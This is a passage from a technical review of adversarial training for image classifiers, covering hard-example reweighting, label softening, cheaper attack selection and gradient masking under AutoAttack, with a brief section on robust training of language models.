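*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* also offers a theory of why hard images do harm. It describes each example by three kinds of features:

- A robust feature, whose signal has strength $\eta$. This is larger than the perturbation limit $\epsilon$, so an attack can weaken the signal but can't reverse it on average.
- Many non-robust features, each with a signal weaker than $\epsilon$. They help on clean images, but an attack can reverse them.
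- A memorization feature, which stands for whatever lets a model recognize one particular training image. It is as strong as the robust feature during training but weaker than $\epsilon$ on new images.

Normal examples have the robust and non-robust features, while hard examples have the non-robust and memorization features. Adversarial training learns to ignore the non-robust features because an attack would turn them against the model. With $m$ normal and $n$ hard training examples, the weights on the other two are

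$$w_{\text{robust}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}, \qquad w_{\text{memorization}} = \frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}$$

If a fifth of the examples are hard, these weights are 0.97 and 0.24. The model now relies less on the robust feature and partly on one that won't hold up on new images. The paper proves that as $n$ grows, robust accuracy falls on both normal and hard test examples. Clean accuracy falls on the normal examples but rises on the hard ones, which is consistent with the loss of clean accuracy when hard examples are removed.

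The theorem assumes much of what it is meant to explain. Its hard examples have no robust feature, and its memorization feature stops being robust on new data. In real images, the strength of robust features varies by degree, which may be why removing more than 20% does harm.

The proof also requires the classifier to have a nonzero bias, a constant that tilts it towards one class. If the bias is zero, $n$ drops out of every accuracy formula and adding more hard examples makes no difference. Zero is the natural value because the two classes are equally common and mirror each other exactly. The model is therefore a useful description of memorization, but the case that hard images lower robustness depends on the experiments.

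### Softer labels and smaller weights

Since no cutoff cleanly separates useful images from harmful ones, *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* recommends keeping every image and softening its label according to its difficulty. An ordinary label asks for 100% probability on the correct class. The softened label asks for

$$\lambda_i = 1 - (1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the image's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ is the target for the hardest image. The other classes share the remaining probability equally. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the hardest cat gets a label of 50% cat and about 5.6% for each of the other nine classes. A cat with a difficulty of 0.2 gets 90% cat.

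This mostly changes the later stages of learning an image. Under cross-entropy, the push towards the correct class is proportional to the target minus the model's probability $p$. When $p$ is 0.2, the hardest cat still pushes the model towards "cat", but with a strength of 0.3 instead of 0.8. The push stops when $p$ reaches the target of 0.5, and reverses above that. The model can still learn that the image is probably a cat, but training doesn't push it to memorize the image with confidence.

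The paper compared this with removing the hardest 10% and with softening every label equally, by about the same average amount on CIFAR-10. These are the accuracies under A³ for models trained with PGD:

| Dataset | No change | Hardest 10% removed | Equal softening | Softening by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.80% | 52.56% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.36% | 28.05% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
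| SVHN | 35.20% | 40.87% | 38.44% | 42.01% |
| STL-10 | 33.12% | 33.15% | 32.05% | 34.75% |

STL-10 is a smaller set of larger photographs. Softening by difficulty did best on all four datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 87.13%. Softening all images equally gained only 0.19 points there, so the benefit depends on treating hard images differently. Robust accuracy rose on both hard and easy classes, by 3.46 points on the five hardest and 1.04 on the five easiest.

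The method also takes little computation, because its difficulty scores come from unaltered images and need no extra attacks. Scoring for ten epochs instead of 90 still gave 53.34%, or about 70% of the gain. Adding label softening to MART, which gives hard images extra weight, raised accuracy under A³ from 52.19% to 53.18%. Emphasizing hard images is therefore compatible with softening their labels, at least in MART.

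The most direct opposite of mining is to give hard images less weight without changing their labels. Doing this with the same difficulty scores raised accuracy under A³ from 51.80% to 53.20%. Liu and colleagues instead weighted each image by the probability that the model currently gives its correct class under attack. They trained an already robust wide network for five more epochs with additional images. Accuracy under AutoAttack reached 55.49% with equal weights and 56.41% with these weights. It rose to 56.99% when they also penalized differences between the model's predictions on clean and attacked images.

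The same rule did badly when *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* applied it to standard PGD training, using the code of Liu and colleagues. Accuracy under A³ fell from 51.81% to 21.93%. A likely reason is that images the model gets wrong receive little weight, so it stays bad at them and their weight remains low. A model that starts out robust gets fewer images wrong, so fewer are caught in this feedback loop, and scores fixed in advance avoid it.

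Liu and colleagues support their view with two earlier methods that reduce robust overfitting and ease the pressure to fit hard images. One gives each image its own perturbation limit, which ends up smaller for hard images. The other gradually replaces each label with a mixture of the label and the model's own predictions, and gives less weight to images whose mixture is uncertain.

The smaller attack limits are hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment by Wang, Zou and colleagues, in which robustness dropped sharply when they left misclassified images unattacked. A weaker attack may keep some of the benefit that is lost when images are not attacked at all. Wang, Zou and colleagues also selected their hard images differently, by errors on clean images.

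### Removing a few hundred images

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested offline and online removal of hard examples on a much smaller scale. They scored each image by the probability the model assigned to its correct class and discarded the lowest-scoring images.

The offline version splits the training set into four parts. For each part, it trains a model on the other three and uses it to score the images in that part. It then permanently removes the lowest-scoring images and trains a new model on the rest. The online version trains a single model, scores every image after each epoch and leaves out the 100 lowest-scoring images for the next epoch only.

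The offline version takes far more computation than the online one. It trains four models, each on three quarters of the data, which takes as much computation as three full runs if each model trains for the full length. The final run brings the total to four times that of plain adversarial training. The online version only has to score unaltered images, which adds about 3%. However, the offline scores are more trustworthy because each comes from a model that has never trained on the image. In the online version, a mislabeled image can look easy once the model has memorized it.

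These are the offline results on CIFAR-10:

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.30% | 48.42% |
| 100 | 84.31% | 49.02% |
| 200 | 82.05% | 47.06% |
| 300 | 82.67% | 49.52% |
| 400 | 84.13% | 48.72% |
| 500 | 84.49% | 49.74% |
| 600 | 84.10% | 49.03% |

The online version reached 49.66%, almost the same as the best offline result. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that both versions work, but the evidence is weak. Over repeated runs without removal, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.54 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.76 points. The gains of 1.32 points offline and 1.24 points online are less than twice that.

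The offline figure is also the best of six runs. If removal had no effect, the best of six runs would still be about 0.7 points above the average. The six runs average 48.85%, only 0.43 points above the baseline.

The results also vary more than removal is likely to explain. Removing 200 images instead of 100 lowered robust accuracy by almost two points, and removing another 100 raised it by two and a half, though each step changes only 0.2% of the training set. On SVHN, removing 300 images raised robust accuracy from 83.21% to 88.51%, but removing 600 lowered it to 78.48%. Hwang and colleagues also found large swings between checkpoints on SVHN, so a five-point gain from a single run is weaker evidence there than it would be on other datasets.

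Early stopping may be a better use of effort. Rice and colleagues reached 53.3% robust accuracy with the best checkpoint of the same kind of network, well above every figure in the table. The attacks may differ slightly, but the gap suggests that the 48.42% baseline had already lost accuracy to robust overfitting.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tried keeping the 100 hardest images in each epoch without attacking them. On CIFAR-10 this gave 48.44%, no better than the baseline. They suggest that some CIFAR-10 images are so poor that even clean training on them does harm, but the spread was 0.54 points, so the result could be due to chance.

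### Have models already learned their failures?

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, dispute the usual assumption behind training more on hard images, which is that the model hasn't learned them well enough. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they measured how far an attack moved the model's raw outputs, the scores it computes before turning them into probabilities. They then compared the images on which the attack succeeded with those on which it failed.

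Random noise changed an ordinary model's outputs more on images it misclassified than on images it classified correctly, as expected. But PGD-20 attacks changed a PGD-trained model's outputs less on the images it misclassified. Adversarial training aims to keep outputs stable under attack, so by that standard the model had learned the misclassified images better than the others. Wang and Liu conclude that the decision boundary lies too close to these images, and that pushing for even more stable outputs keeps the model from using information that could help place the boundary better.

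A simpler explanation, however, is that the outputs can change little on a hard image because the model barely recognizes it to begin with. Suppose the correct class leads by 6 on an easy image and an attack cuts the lead to 3. On a hard image it leads by 1, and the attack leaves it trailing by 0.5, so the outputs move half as far. More training on such images might still help. MART's results also suggest this, since its term for keeping predictions stable helped most on the images that the model misclassified.

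Wang and Liu try to fix the problem they describe by adding a term that encourages the outputs to change at a steady rate between the clean image and the attacked one. Averaged over three runs, the term raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 48.00% with PGD training, but lowered it slightly with TRADES, from 47.62% to 47.47%. The term applies equally to every image, so even the gain with PGD training doesn't show that hard images should get less training.

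### Keeping the easy images

The preference for easy images extends to ordinary training. *The Easy Path to Robustness* presents EasyCore, which keeps only the easiest part of a training set. It scores an image by how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the pixels, averaged over training:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \big\|\nabla_x \ell(f_{\theta_t}(x), y)\big\|_2$$

Here $N$ is the number of epochs and $\theta_t$ is the model's weights at epoch $t$. A low score means the model learned the image early and small changes to the image have little effect. The paper argues that training on such images gives a smoother decision boundary. It illustrates this with 1,200 points in two classes, where the boundary has far fewer bends after training on the easiest 720 points than on all of them.

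EasyCore raised accuracy under attack by up to 7% in ordinary training and up to 5% in adversarial training with TRADES, compared with other ways of choosing a subset. These gains support keeping the easy images when one has to discard data. But because the comparison wasn't with the full dataset, they don't show that discarding the hard images makes a model more robust.

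## The case for selecting examples to save computation

A third group of researchers mainly wants the same robustness for less computation. In PGD-10 training, the attack uses ten of the eleven passes per image. Attacking only a fraction $f$ of the images and training on the rest unaltered would take an average of $1+10f$ passes per image. Training would be 1.8 times as fast if half the images were attacked, and 3.1 times as fast if a quarter were.

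The selection has to take very little computation, because a method that fully attacks every image to decide which ones to attack saves nothing. HEM adds attacks and OHEM only avoids adding any, so neither saves computation as it stands.

A method meant to save computation at equal robustness also needs different evidence from one meant to raise robustness, which only has to beat the baseline. The computation-saving method has to lose very little robustness, and it should lose less than simpler ways to save computation would, such as attacking random images or taking fewer attack steps on every image.

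### Spending the attack near the boundary

*BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorts training images into three groups by the model's current predictions. Outliers are images the model gets wrong even without an attack, boundary images are those it gets right only without an attack, and robust images are those it gets right either way.

They first tested which group needs the attack, using a small network and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used a ten-step attack to identify the true boundary, robust and outlier images in each batch, then left one group unattacked and tried attacks of up to seven steps on the other two. Ordinary PGD-7 training reached 90.6% robust accuracy. When boundary images were left unattacked, no setting got above 40%. The best setting reached 89.2% when robust images were left unattacked, and about one point more than PGD-7 training when outliers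 were.

The result for outliers seems to contradict the experiment by Wang, Zou and colleagues, in which robustness fell drastically when they left misclassified images unattacked. But Wang, Zou and colleagues chose those images in advance and never attacked them, while Hua and colleagues regroup the images in every batch. An outlier therefore joins the boundary group and starts to be attacked once the model learns to classify it. MNIST is also much easier than CIFAR-10, which may explain part of the difference.

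Finding the true groups takes a full attack, so BulletTrain predicts them from the clean images. It scores each image by the variance of the model's probabilities across the classes, and makes the score negative if the prediction is wrong. An image with 0.9 for the correct class and the rest split equally among nine other classes scores 0.071. An image with 0.5 for the correct class and 0.4 for one wrong class scores only 0.031, so it probably lies closer to the decision boundary.

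Images with negative scores are outliers. To sort the others, Hua and colleagues keep a running average of robust accuracy in recent batches and multiply it by a safety factor of 0.8. If the average is 60%, the 48% of the batch with the highest scores count as robust, and the remaining images with positive scores count as boundary images.

Hua and colleagues applied this to TRADES and MART, which already compute the model's output on every clean image, so the prediction adds almost no computation. Boundary images get ten attack steps, robust images up to two and outliers none. In the main TRADES run on CIFAR-10, 28% of images were boundary images, 54% were robust and 18% were outliers. This works out to 3.9 attack steps per image instead of ten.

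| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | – |
| TRADES with BulletTrain, two steps on robust images | 85.89% | 56.35% | 2.2 times |
| TRADES with BulletTrain, no steps on robust images | 87.50% | 52.10% | 2.7 times |
| MART | 84.17% | 57.39% | – |
| MART with BulletTrain, two steps on robust images | 86.60% | 58.74% | 1.9 times |

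The TRADES baseline took almost 45 hours to train, so a speed-up of 2.2 saves about a day. Hua and colleagues say the speed-up did not reduce accuracy. This is true for MART, but TRADES lost 0.26 points under PGD-20. That loss is small enough to be chance, and it almost disappeared under PGD-100 with ten restarts, where TRADES scored 54.32% with BulletTrain and 54.33% without it. Removing the last two steps from the robust images lowered accuracy by more than four points, so even images that look safe need some attack steps.

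BulletTrain also did better than shortening the attack equally for every image. Three steps on every image gave 53.52% robust accuracy at a calculated speed-up of 2.8. BulletTrain gave 56.0% at the same speed-up, with six steps on boundary images and two on robust ones. At a speed-up of 3.7, the gap grew to more than five points. This is good evidence that varying the number of steps between images is a better way to save computation than weakening the attack on all of them. Hua and colleagues didn't try giving the long attacks to random images, though, so it is less clear how much the choice of images matters.

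### Dropping easy images partway through the attack

BulletTrain decides how long to attack each image before the attack begins. Lin, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness*, instead start the attack on every image and decide after a few steps. Their method, HAM, works like this on CIFAR-10:

1. Attack every image in the batch with three PGD steps.
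2. Drop the images that the model still classifies correctly. They get no more attack steps and play no part in the weight update.
3. Attack the remaining images with seven more steps.
4. Train on those images, with more weight on the ones whose outputs changed most in a single attack step.

Easy images made up 53.6% of the training set. If HAM drops them after three steps, it needs an average of 6.7 passes per image instead of 11, a saving of 39%. Lin and colleagues measured a slightly larger saving of about 45%, as the time per epoch fell from 142 seconds to 78. They also report this saving as 46%.

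The saving over a whole run is probably smaller, because HAM starts only after epoch 50 of 120. Training was unstable when HAM started at the beginning. If 78 seconds is the time for an epoch with HAM active, the whole run takes about 3.5 hours instead of 4.7, or 26% less.

The three-step test is also imprecise. About a quarter of the images that the model still classifies correctly after three steps would be misclassified by the tenth, so HAM drops some images near the decision boundary along with the safe ones.

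Lin and colleagues wanted to save time and also make robustness more even across classes. Like the GAIRAT paper, they argue that ordinary adversarial training spends too much effort on safe images, and they add that these come mostly from easy classes. The model was more confident on the attacked image than on the clean one for 27.7% of airplanes but only 4.1% of cats. Under PGD-20, HAM raised accuracy on the weakest CIFAR-10 class from 14.5% to 35.8% and average accuracy from 43.4% to 52.0%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

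Dropping up to 40% of the images at random left accuracy on the weakest class at 15% to 17%, so training on fewer images doesn't explain the improvement by itself. The improvement could come from the choice of images or from the extra weights, which the random version lacked. Combined with MART, HAM also reduced the time per epoch from 131 seconds to 99 and raised accuracy on the weakest class from 24.5% to 49.0%.

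However, the 43.4% baseline is about ten points below what early stopping gives on the same kind of network, so HAM's 52.0% might be no better than plain training stopped at the right time. HAM also resembles GAIRAT in training almost entirely on failures, and Lin and colleagues tested it only with PGD-20. The time saving is therefore better established than the accuracy gain.

### Leaving most images unattacked

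A simpler way to save computation is to leave some images out of the attack. In *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, Gupta and Narayan (2023) use two crude tests that need no gradients to choose which images to attack. One changes every pixel by a random amount of up to 60 on a 0 to 255 scale, and the other draws a few grid lines across the image. They run both tests three times and attack only the images whose predicted class changes, which make up about 30% to 40% of the training set. They repeat the selection every four epochs.

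Selecting examples made training 3.5 times as fast on MNIST, cutting the time from 37.9 minutes to 10.8, and twice as fast on CIFAR-10, cutting it from 49.7 hours to 25.1. Robust accuracy rose by one point on MNIST and fell by 0.64 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where the baseline method already saved computation by reusing gradients, training became only 1.2 times as fast, and robust accuracy fell by 1.68 points.

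The filter doesn't account for all of these savings, because Gupta and Narayan also switched to ordinary training for two out of every three weight updates. They didn't measure the two changes separately or try attacking randomly chosen images. The robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 86%, is also hard to interpret. The perturbation limit was 4/255, half the usual one, and they don't name the attack used for testing. The CIFAR-10 baseline was trained with FGSM, a single-step attack, so the scores may not hold under a stronger one.

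It is unclear whether sensitivity to noise is a reason to attack an image, since one group attacks the most sensitive images, another removes them, and both report savings. *Q-TART* (2022) describes the removal method, which measures how much random noise changes the network's internal features for each image and permanently removes the most sensitive images from the training set. Ganesh, Yasaei Sekeh and Corso argue that these images distort the decision boundary. Combined with existing adversarial training methods, removing them raised robustness by over 1.3% and cut training time by up to 17.9%.

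The best evidence on leaving images unattacked comes from Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*. They chose which images to attack before training started and never attacked the rest, so the model could be robust on images like the rest only if robustness carried over from the attacked ones. BulletTrain and HAM, by contrast, can attack any image when it becomes vulnerable, so the model may eventually train on attacked versions of nearly all of them. Losch and colleagues tested with AutoAttack, and their main experiments limited the overall size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel.

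Robustness carried over surprisingly well, even between classes. When Losch and colleagues attacked only the cats in CIFAR-10 during training, the model reached 37.8% robust accuracy on the other nine classes, compared with about zero after ordinary training. Attacking only the cars gave 17.1%. Similarity between classes mattered less than one might expect. For example, robust accuracy on trucks was 56% after training with attacks on birds but only 35% after training with attacks on cars. Classes that are hard to classify were generally more useful to attack.

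They then selected individual images, starting with those an ordinary model was least certain about. They used PGD-7, which takes eight passes per image when training attacks every image. The pass counts are estimates and exclude the computation needed to rank the images.

| CIFAR-10 images attacked | Passes per image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.7 | 91.9% | 52.1% |
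| 10,000 | 2.4 | 91.2% | 59.1% |
| 15,000 | 3.1 | 90.5% | 63.3% |
| 25,000 | 4.5 | 89.4% | 66.3% |
| All 50,000 | 8.0 | 89.2% | 69.0% |

Attacking half the images saved 44% of the passes and lowered robust accuracy by 2.7 points. But ranking the images requires training an ordinary model first. If that model trains for the same number of epochs, it adds one pass per image and reduces the saving to 31%.

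Ranking the images by hardness may add little, because attacking random images worked about as well as attacking the hardest ones for every subset size and on all three datasets, including CIFAR-100 and a 200-class part of ImageNet. Attacking the easiest images first was much worse. Losch and colleagues suggest that variety among the attacked images may matter more than closeness to the decision boundary. The choice of hardness measure also made little difference. On CIFAR-100, with 5,000 images attacked, their own measure gave 21.0% robust accuracy and BulletTrain's score gave 22.3%.

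Attacking only the hardest images can also make robust accuracy collapse. With the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel, attacking only the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10 gave 0% robust accuracy, while random or easy subsets of the same size didn't cause a collapse. Losch and colleagues compare this to the sudden failures of single-step training. Using more, smaller attack steps reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

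Robustness also carried over to other datasets. Losch and colleagues trained a network while attacking 30% of the images in CIFAR-100 or the ImageNet subset, then kept its features and trained a new final classifier for a different dataset. Robustness on the new dataset was close to what they got by attacking every image, as long as the attacked images had extra weight in the loss.

### Attacking a quarter of each batch

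*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, from December 2025, reports that carefully chosen images do better than random ones. If they didn't, most selection rules would be unnecessary. Its method, Selective Adversarial Training, attacks a quarter of each batch and favors images with a small margin, which is the gap in raw outputs between the correct class and its strongest rival. An image with a margin of 0.5 is ten times as likely to be picked first as one with a margin of 5. The method ignores the sign of the margin, so images that the model gets confidently wrong also have a low chance of being picked. Every image also contributes an ordinary loss on its clean version.

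On CIFAR-10, this rule reached 40.25% accuracy under PGD-40, compared with 38.02% for attacking every image and 30.23% for attacking a random quarter. A second rule, which favors images whose gradients point in the same direction as the batch average, reached only 32.19%.

Training time fell by 22%, from 255.62 minutes to 198.53, though the paper calls this a nearly twofold reduction. The method should need about 3.75 passes per image instead of 11, a saving of 66%. The paper doesn't explain why the measured saving is so much smaller.

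There are also reasons to doubt the accuracies:

- The setup promises results under AutoAttack, but the tables report only PGD-40.
- A model with ordinary training scored 11.55% under the attack. Such models usually score about zero at this limit, so the attack may have been too weak.
- The model trained with random selection had a clean accuracy of 71.28%, seven points lower than with full adversarial training. Losch and colleagues found that attacking fewer images raised clean accuracy, so this control may have trained badly.

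A new test didn't reproduce the advantage over random selection. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, compared the margin rule with their own method, AGAT, over three runs each. These are the CIFAR-10 results from both papers:

| Images attacked | *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, 25% of each batch (PGD-40) | Asante and colleagues, 20% of each batch (PGD-50) |
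|---|---|---|
| All (full training) | 38.02% | 36.09% |
| Random | 30.23% | 31.95% |
| Smallest margins favored | 40.25% | 31.92% |
| Chosen by AGAT | – | 38.49% |

In the new test, the margin rule did no better than chance and four points worse than full training. It also took about 100 minutes, compared with 19 for full training. Asante and colleagues don't explain why it was so slow, and a problem with the implementation could have affected the accuracy too.

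AGAT selects images by how steeply the model's outputs change, because the margin alone doesn't determine how close an image is to the boundary. That distance is roughly the margin divided by how quickly it shrinks as the pixels change. An image with a margin of 6 that shrinks by 3 per unit of change is closer to the boundary than one with a margin of 2 that shrinks by 0.5, but the margin rule would choose the second image. AGAT makes an augmented copy of each image, divides the change in the model's outputs by the change in the pixels, and attacks the images with the highest ratios.

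But the score leaves out the margin, so AGAT may attack steep images that are still far from the boundary. The theory behind the score also assumes that the augmented copy is close to the original, but the augmentations include flips, crops and erased patches, which usually change pixels by far more than 8/255.

AGAT took 14% less time than full training on CIFAR-10 and 56% less on CIFAR-100. These datasets have the same number of images of the same size, and AGAT took about 16 minutes on each. Full training took 19 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 37 on CIFAR-100, so the two baselines probably had different settings, which makes AGAT's time saving hard to estimate.

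Both papers' accuracies for full training are also far below the early-stopping baseline, so the models may not have trained for long enough. A selection rule that speeds up early learning could look better in such a comparison without improving a fully trained model.

Selection also has to compete with single-step attacks on every image, which need only two passes per image. Attacking a quarter of the images with PGD-10 takes an average of 3.5 passes per image. Matching the single-step figure would mean attacking only 10% of the images, the level at which choosing the hardest ones led to collapse. *SORA* (2026) presents a single-step method that, when tested with AutoAttack, was the only fast method to consistently match or beat the best result across all the settings tried. If single-step training is now that reliable, ten-step attacks on a subset need to give noticeably better robustness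 to be worthwhile.

### Language models

Selection could save much more in language models, where finding one attack takes far more computation. An attacker can't change a word slightly, as they can a pixel, so they have to search through many possible replacements and run the model repeatedly.

Reusing attacks is one way to reduce the search for them. R2D2, a training method introduced in 2024 with the HarmBench test suite for language models, keeps a pool of earlier attacks and continually refreshes it, so it doesn't have to find every attack from scratch. Some attacks in the pool presumably stop working as the model changes, much as HEM-4's marks go out of date.

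Even with a pool, the search takes a lot of computation. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied language models that classify text, for example as spam. They estimate that one training step of R2D2 takes 22 times the computation of latent adversarial training on Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters, and five to six times on two smaller models. Latent adversarial training changes the model's internal representations instead of the input words. These representations are continuous, so PGD works on them, but eight PGD steps still take about two thirds of that method's computation.

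In July 2026, He and colleagues published a way to reduce the computation those steps need. They make a copy of the model without the least important quarter of the neurons in certain layers, find the perturbation on this copy, and use that perturbation to train the full model. On one of the smaller models tested, this reduced the computation per training step by 20%, but the success rate of a standard text attack on the trained model rose from 26% to 33%. Removing a random quarter of the neurons instead raised the success rate to 95%, and removing the least important half raised it to 89%.

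The full method also trains only a tiny part of the model, and takes 29.6% less computation on average than latent adversarial training. But the resulting model is somewhat less robust. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same attack succeeded 15% of the time after training with the full method, compared with 2% after latent adversarial training.

The smaller copy reduces the computation needed for each attack, but He and colleagues still attack every example. If attacks take two thirds of the total computation, attacking only a quarter of the examples would halve that total, a larger reduction than the smaller copy gives. This would work only if robustness carries over between texts as it does between images, which He and colleagues don't test.

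None of the studies discussed here compares bootstrap resampling, offline mining and online mining for language models. Online mining would probably save even more computation over offline mining for language models than it does for images, because offline mining would repeat a computationally intensive search for every training example.

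## Whether the gains survive stronger attacks

Most of the evidence for training more on hard examples comes from PGD, while the best evidence for training less on them comes from AutoAttack and A³. Giving hard examples very large weights can make a model look robust under PGD when it isn't. The clearest case is GAIRAT, which beats ordinary adversarial training by several points under PGD but does much worse under AutoAttack.

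### How reweighting can mislead PGD

PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the scale of the model's raw outputs. If $z_i$ is the output for class $i$, $y$ is the correct class, and the attacker multiplies all outputs by $c$, the gradient is

$$c\sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$ after the multiplication. The attack therefore tries to raise every wrong class at once, in proportion to its probability.

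The attack's gradient can vanish if the outputs are very far apart, as Croce and Hein found. If the outputs are very close together, the attack wastes most of its computation on classes the model has no chance of predicting.

For example, suppose a model's outputs for a picture of a cat are 1.0 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0 for the other eight classes. Dog is the only wrong class with an output close to cat's, but it gets only 22% of the weight that the loss gradient puts on the wrong classes. If the attacker multiplies the outputs by ten, dog's share rises to 99.7%. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the attack improves because the gradient's direction is better, not because the gradient is larger.

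Very uneven weights could cause this second problem. GAIRAT gives an image almost no weight once it survives all ten PGD steps, so training stops making the model more confident about that image, even if another attack would succeed. Its outputs for that image can then stay close together.

### Multiplying GAIRAT's outputs by ten

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with PGD after multiplying its outputs by various constants. PGD+ in this table takes 40 steps from each of five starting points.

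| Training method | PGD-20 | PGD-20, outputs × 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, outputs × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

A fair comparison judges each model by the attack that damages it most. By that standard, GAIRAT, which leads by seven points under PGD-20, trails by almost three. Multiplying the outputs weakened the attack on the ordinary model, as expected if its outputs were already well scaled.

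Even this comparison may be too favorable to GAIRAT, because 46.73% is the ordinary model's accuracy at the last checkpoint, after robust overfitting. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* gives 51.96% for the ordinary model's best checkpoint. GAIRAT's best checkpoint might also score higher, but Hitaj and colleagues didn't test it.

More PGD steps did not reveal GAIRAT's weakness. Its accuracy barely fell under a 200-step attack with very small steps, presumably because those steps followed the same misleading gradient.

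The GAIRAT paper concedes that its method can't defend equally well against every attack, and argues that nobody should expect this from training against a single attack. This argument is weak because the rescaled attack is still PGD with the same perturbation limit, and adversarial training is supposed to protect against the worst change within that limit.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, also found that the problem occurs even with attacks used in training. When they trained GAIRAT against the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which compares raw outputs directly, its accuracy under that attack still dropped.

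### What AutoAttack finds

Hitaj and colleagues suspected that AutoAttack would expose GAIRAT too, and later tests confirmed it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* reports GAIRAT's accuracy under each part of AutoAttack, using a wide network on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | GAIRAT | ARoW |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 67.27% | 58.38% |
| Improved PGD, cross-entropy loss | 63.14% | 56.07% |
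| Improved PGD, scale-free loss | 46.48% | 55.17% |
| FAB | 49.35% | 56.69% |
| Square Attack, no gradients | 55.19% | 63.50% |

ARoW is that paper's own method, described below. Switching the improved PGD to a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs lowers GAIRAT's accuracy by almost 17 points. Square Attack also lowers GAIRAT's accuracy more than PGD-20 does. An attack that doesn't use gradients shouldn't be more effective than one that does, so this is strong evidence of gradient masking.

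Some gap between PGD and AutoAttack is normal. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared a 100-step cross-entropy attack with AutoAttack on 15 published CIFAR-10 models and found a gap of 1.2 to 3.4 points for 13 of them. GAIRAT's gap on the wide network above is about 21 points.

However, the failure may depend on the training data. Hitaj and colleagues note that a GAIRAT model trained with extra images scored 59% under AutoAttack, close to the 59.53% that Yu and colleagues list for a model trained with extra unlabelled data. GAIRAT may therefore do little harm when data is plentiful, although this comparison shows no benefit from it.

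### Three gentler schemes

Three later methods try to keep the benefit of favouring hard examples without GAIRAT's weakness.

Gao and colleagues found that GAIRAT gave about four fifths of the training images a weight below 0.2. They also found that the 10,000 images most vulnerable to PGD differed from the 10,000 most vulnerable to CW, so an image that looks safe under one attack may still need training against another. Their method, local reweighting (LRAT), therefore attacks each image with both and weights each attacked version by $2\sqrt{1-V}$, where $V$ is the probability of the correct class for PGD and the probability margin for CW. A minimum total weight keeps every image in training. The formula still gives harder images more weight overall, although Gao and colleagues describe it as reweighting within each image instead of between images. The second attack roughly doubles the computation.

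**Anti-robust weighting (ARoW).** This method reweights the KL term in TRADES. For a clean image $x$ and its attacked version $\hat{x}$, ARoW's loss is

$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(x,y) + 2\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big)\,\big(1-p_y(\hat{x})\big)$$

The first term is cross-entropy with a slightly softened label. The last factor gives the KL term more weight when the attack leaves the correct class with a low probability. This factor comes from a new upper bound on the error rate under attack. If the correct class keeps more than half the probability under the worst attack, no attack can change the prediction, so the bound counts a changed prediction only when that probability falls below one half. Replacing this cutoff with a smooth function gives the factor $2(1-p_y(\hat{x}))$. As the paper acknowledges, the final loss is no longer strictly a bound, because the KL term isn't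 a bound.

**Vulnerability-aware reweighting (VIR).** Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, combine the model's confidence on the clean image with the amount by which the attack changes its prediction:

$$w = \alpha\, e^{-\gamma p_y(x)}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big) + \beta$$

The weight is largest when the model was unsure before the attack and the attack changed its prediction a lot. The constant $\beta$ sets the minimum weight. VIR-AT applies the weight to the whole adversarial loss, and VIR-TRADES applies it only to the KL term.

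The next table compares each method with its unweighted version from the same paper, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. To show how uneven the weights are, it also gives the weight of the hard cat from the MART example (probability 0.15 for the correct class after the attack) relative to that of the easy cat (0.70). For LRAT, the figure covers only the PGD version.

| Method | Tested by | Hard cat's relative weight | Change under PGD | Change under AutoAttack |
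|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | Gao and colleagues | over 20,000 | +5.13 | −16.00 |
| GAIRAT | Fakorede and colleagues | over 20,000 | +3.33 | −15.03 |
| GAIRAT | ARoW paper | over 20,000 | +11.41 | −7.95 |
| MAIL-AT | Fakorede and colleagues | about 11,000 | +3.67 | −3.70 |
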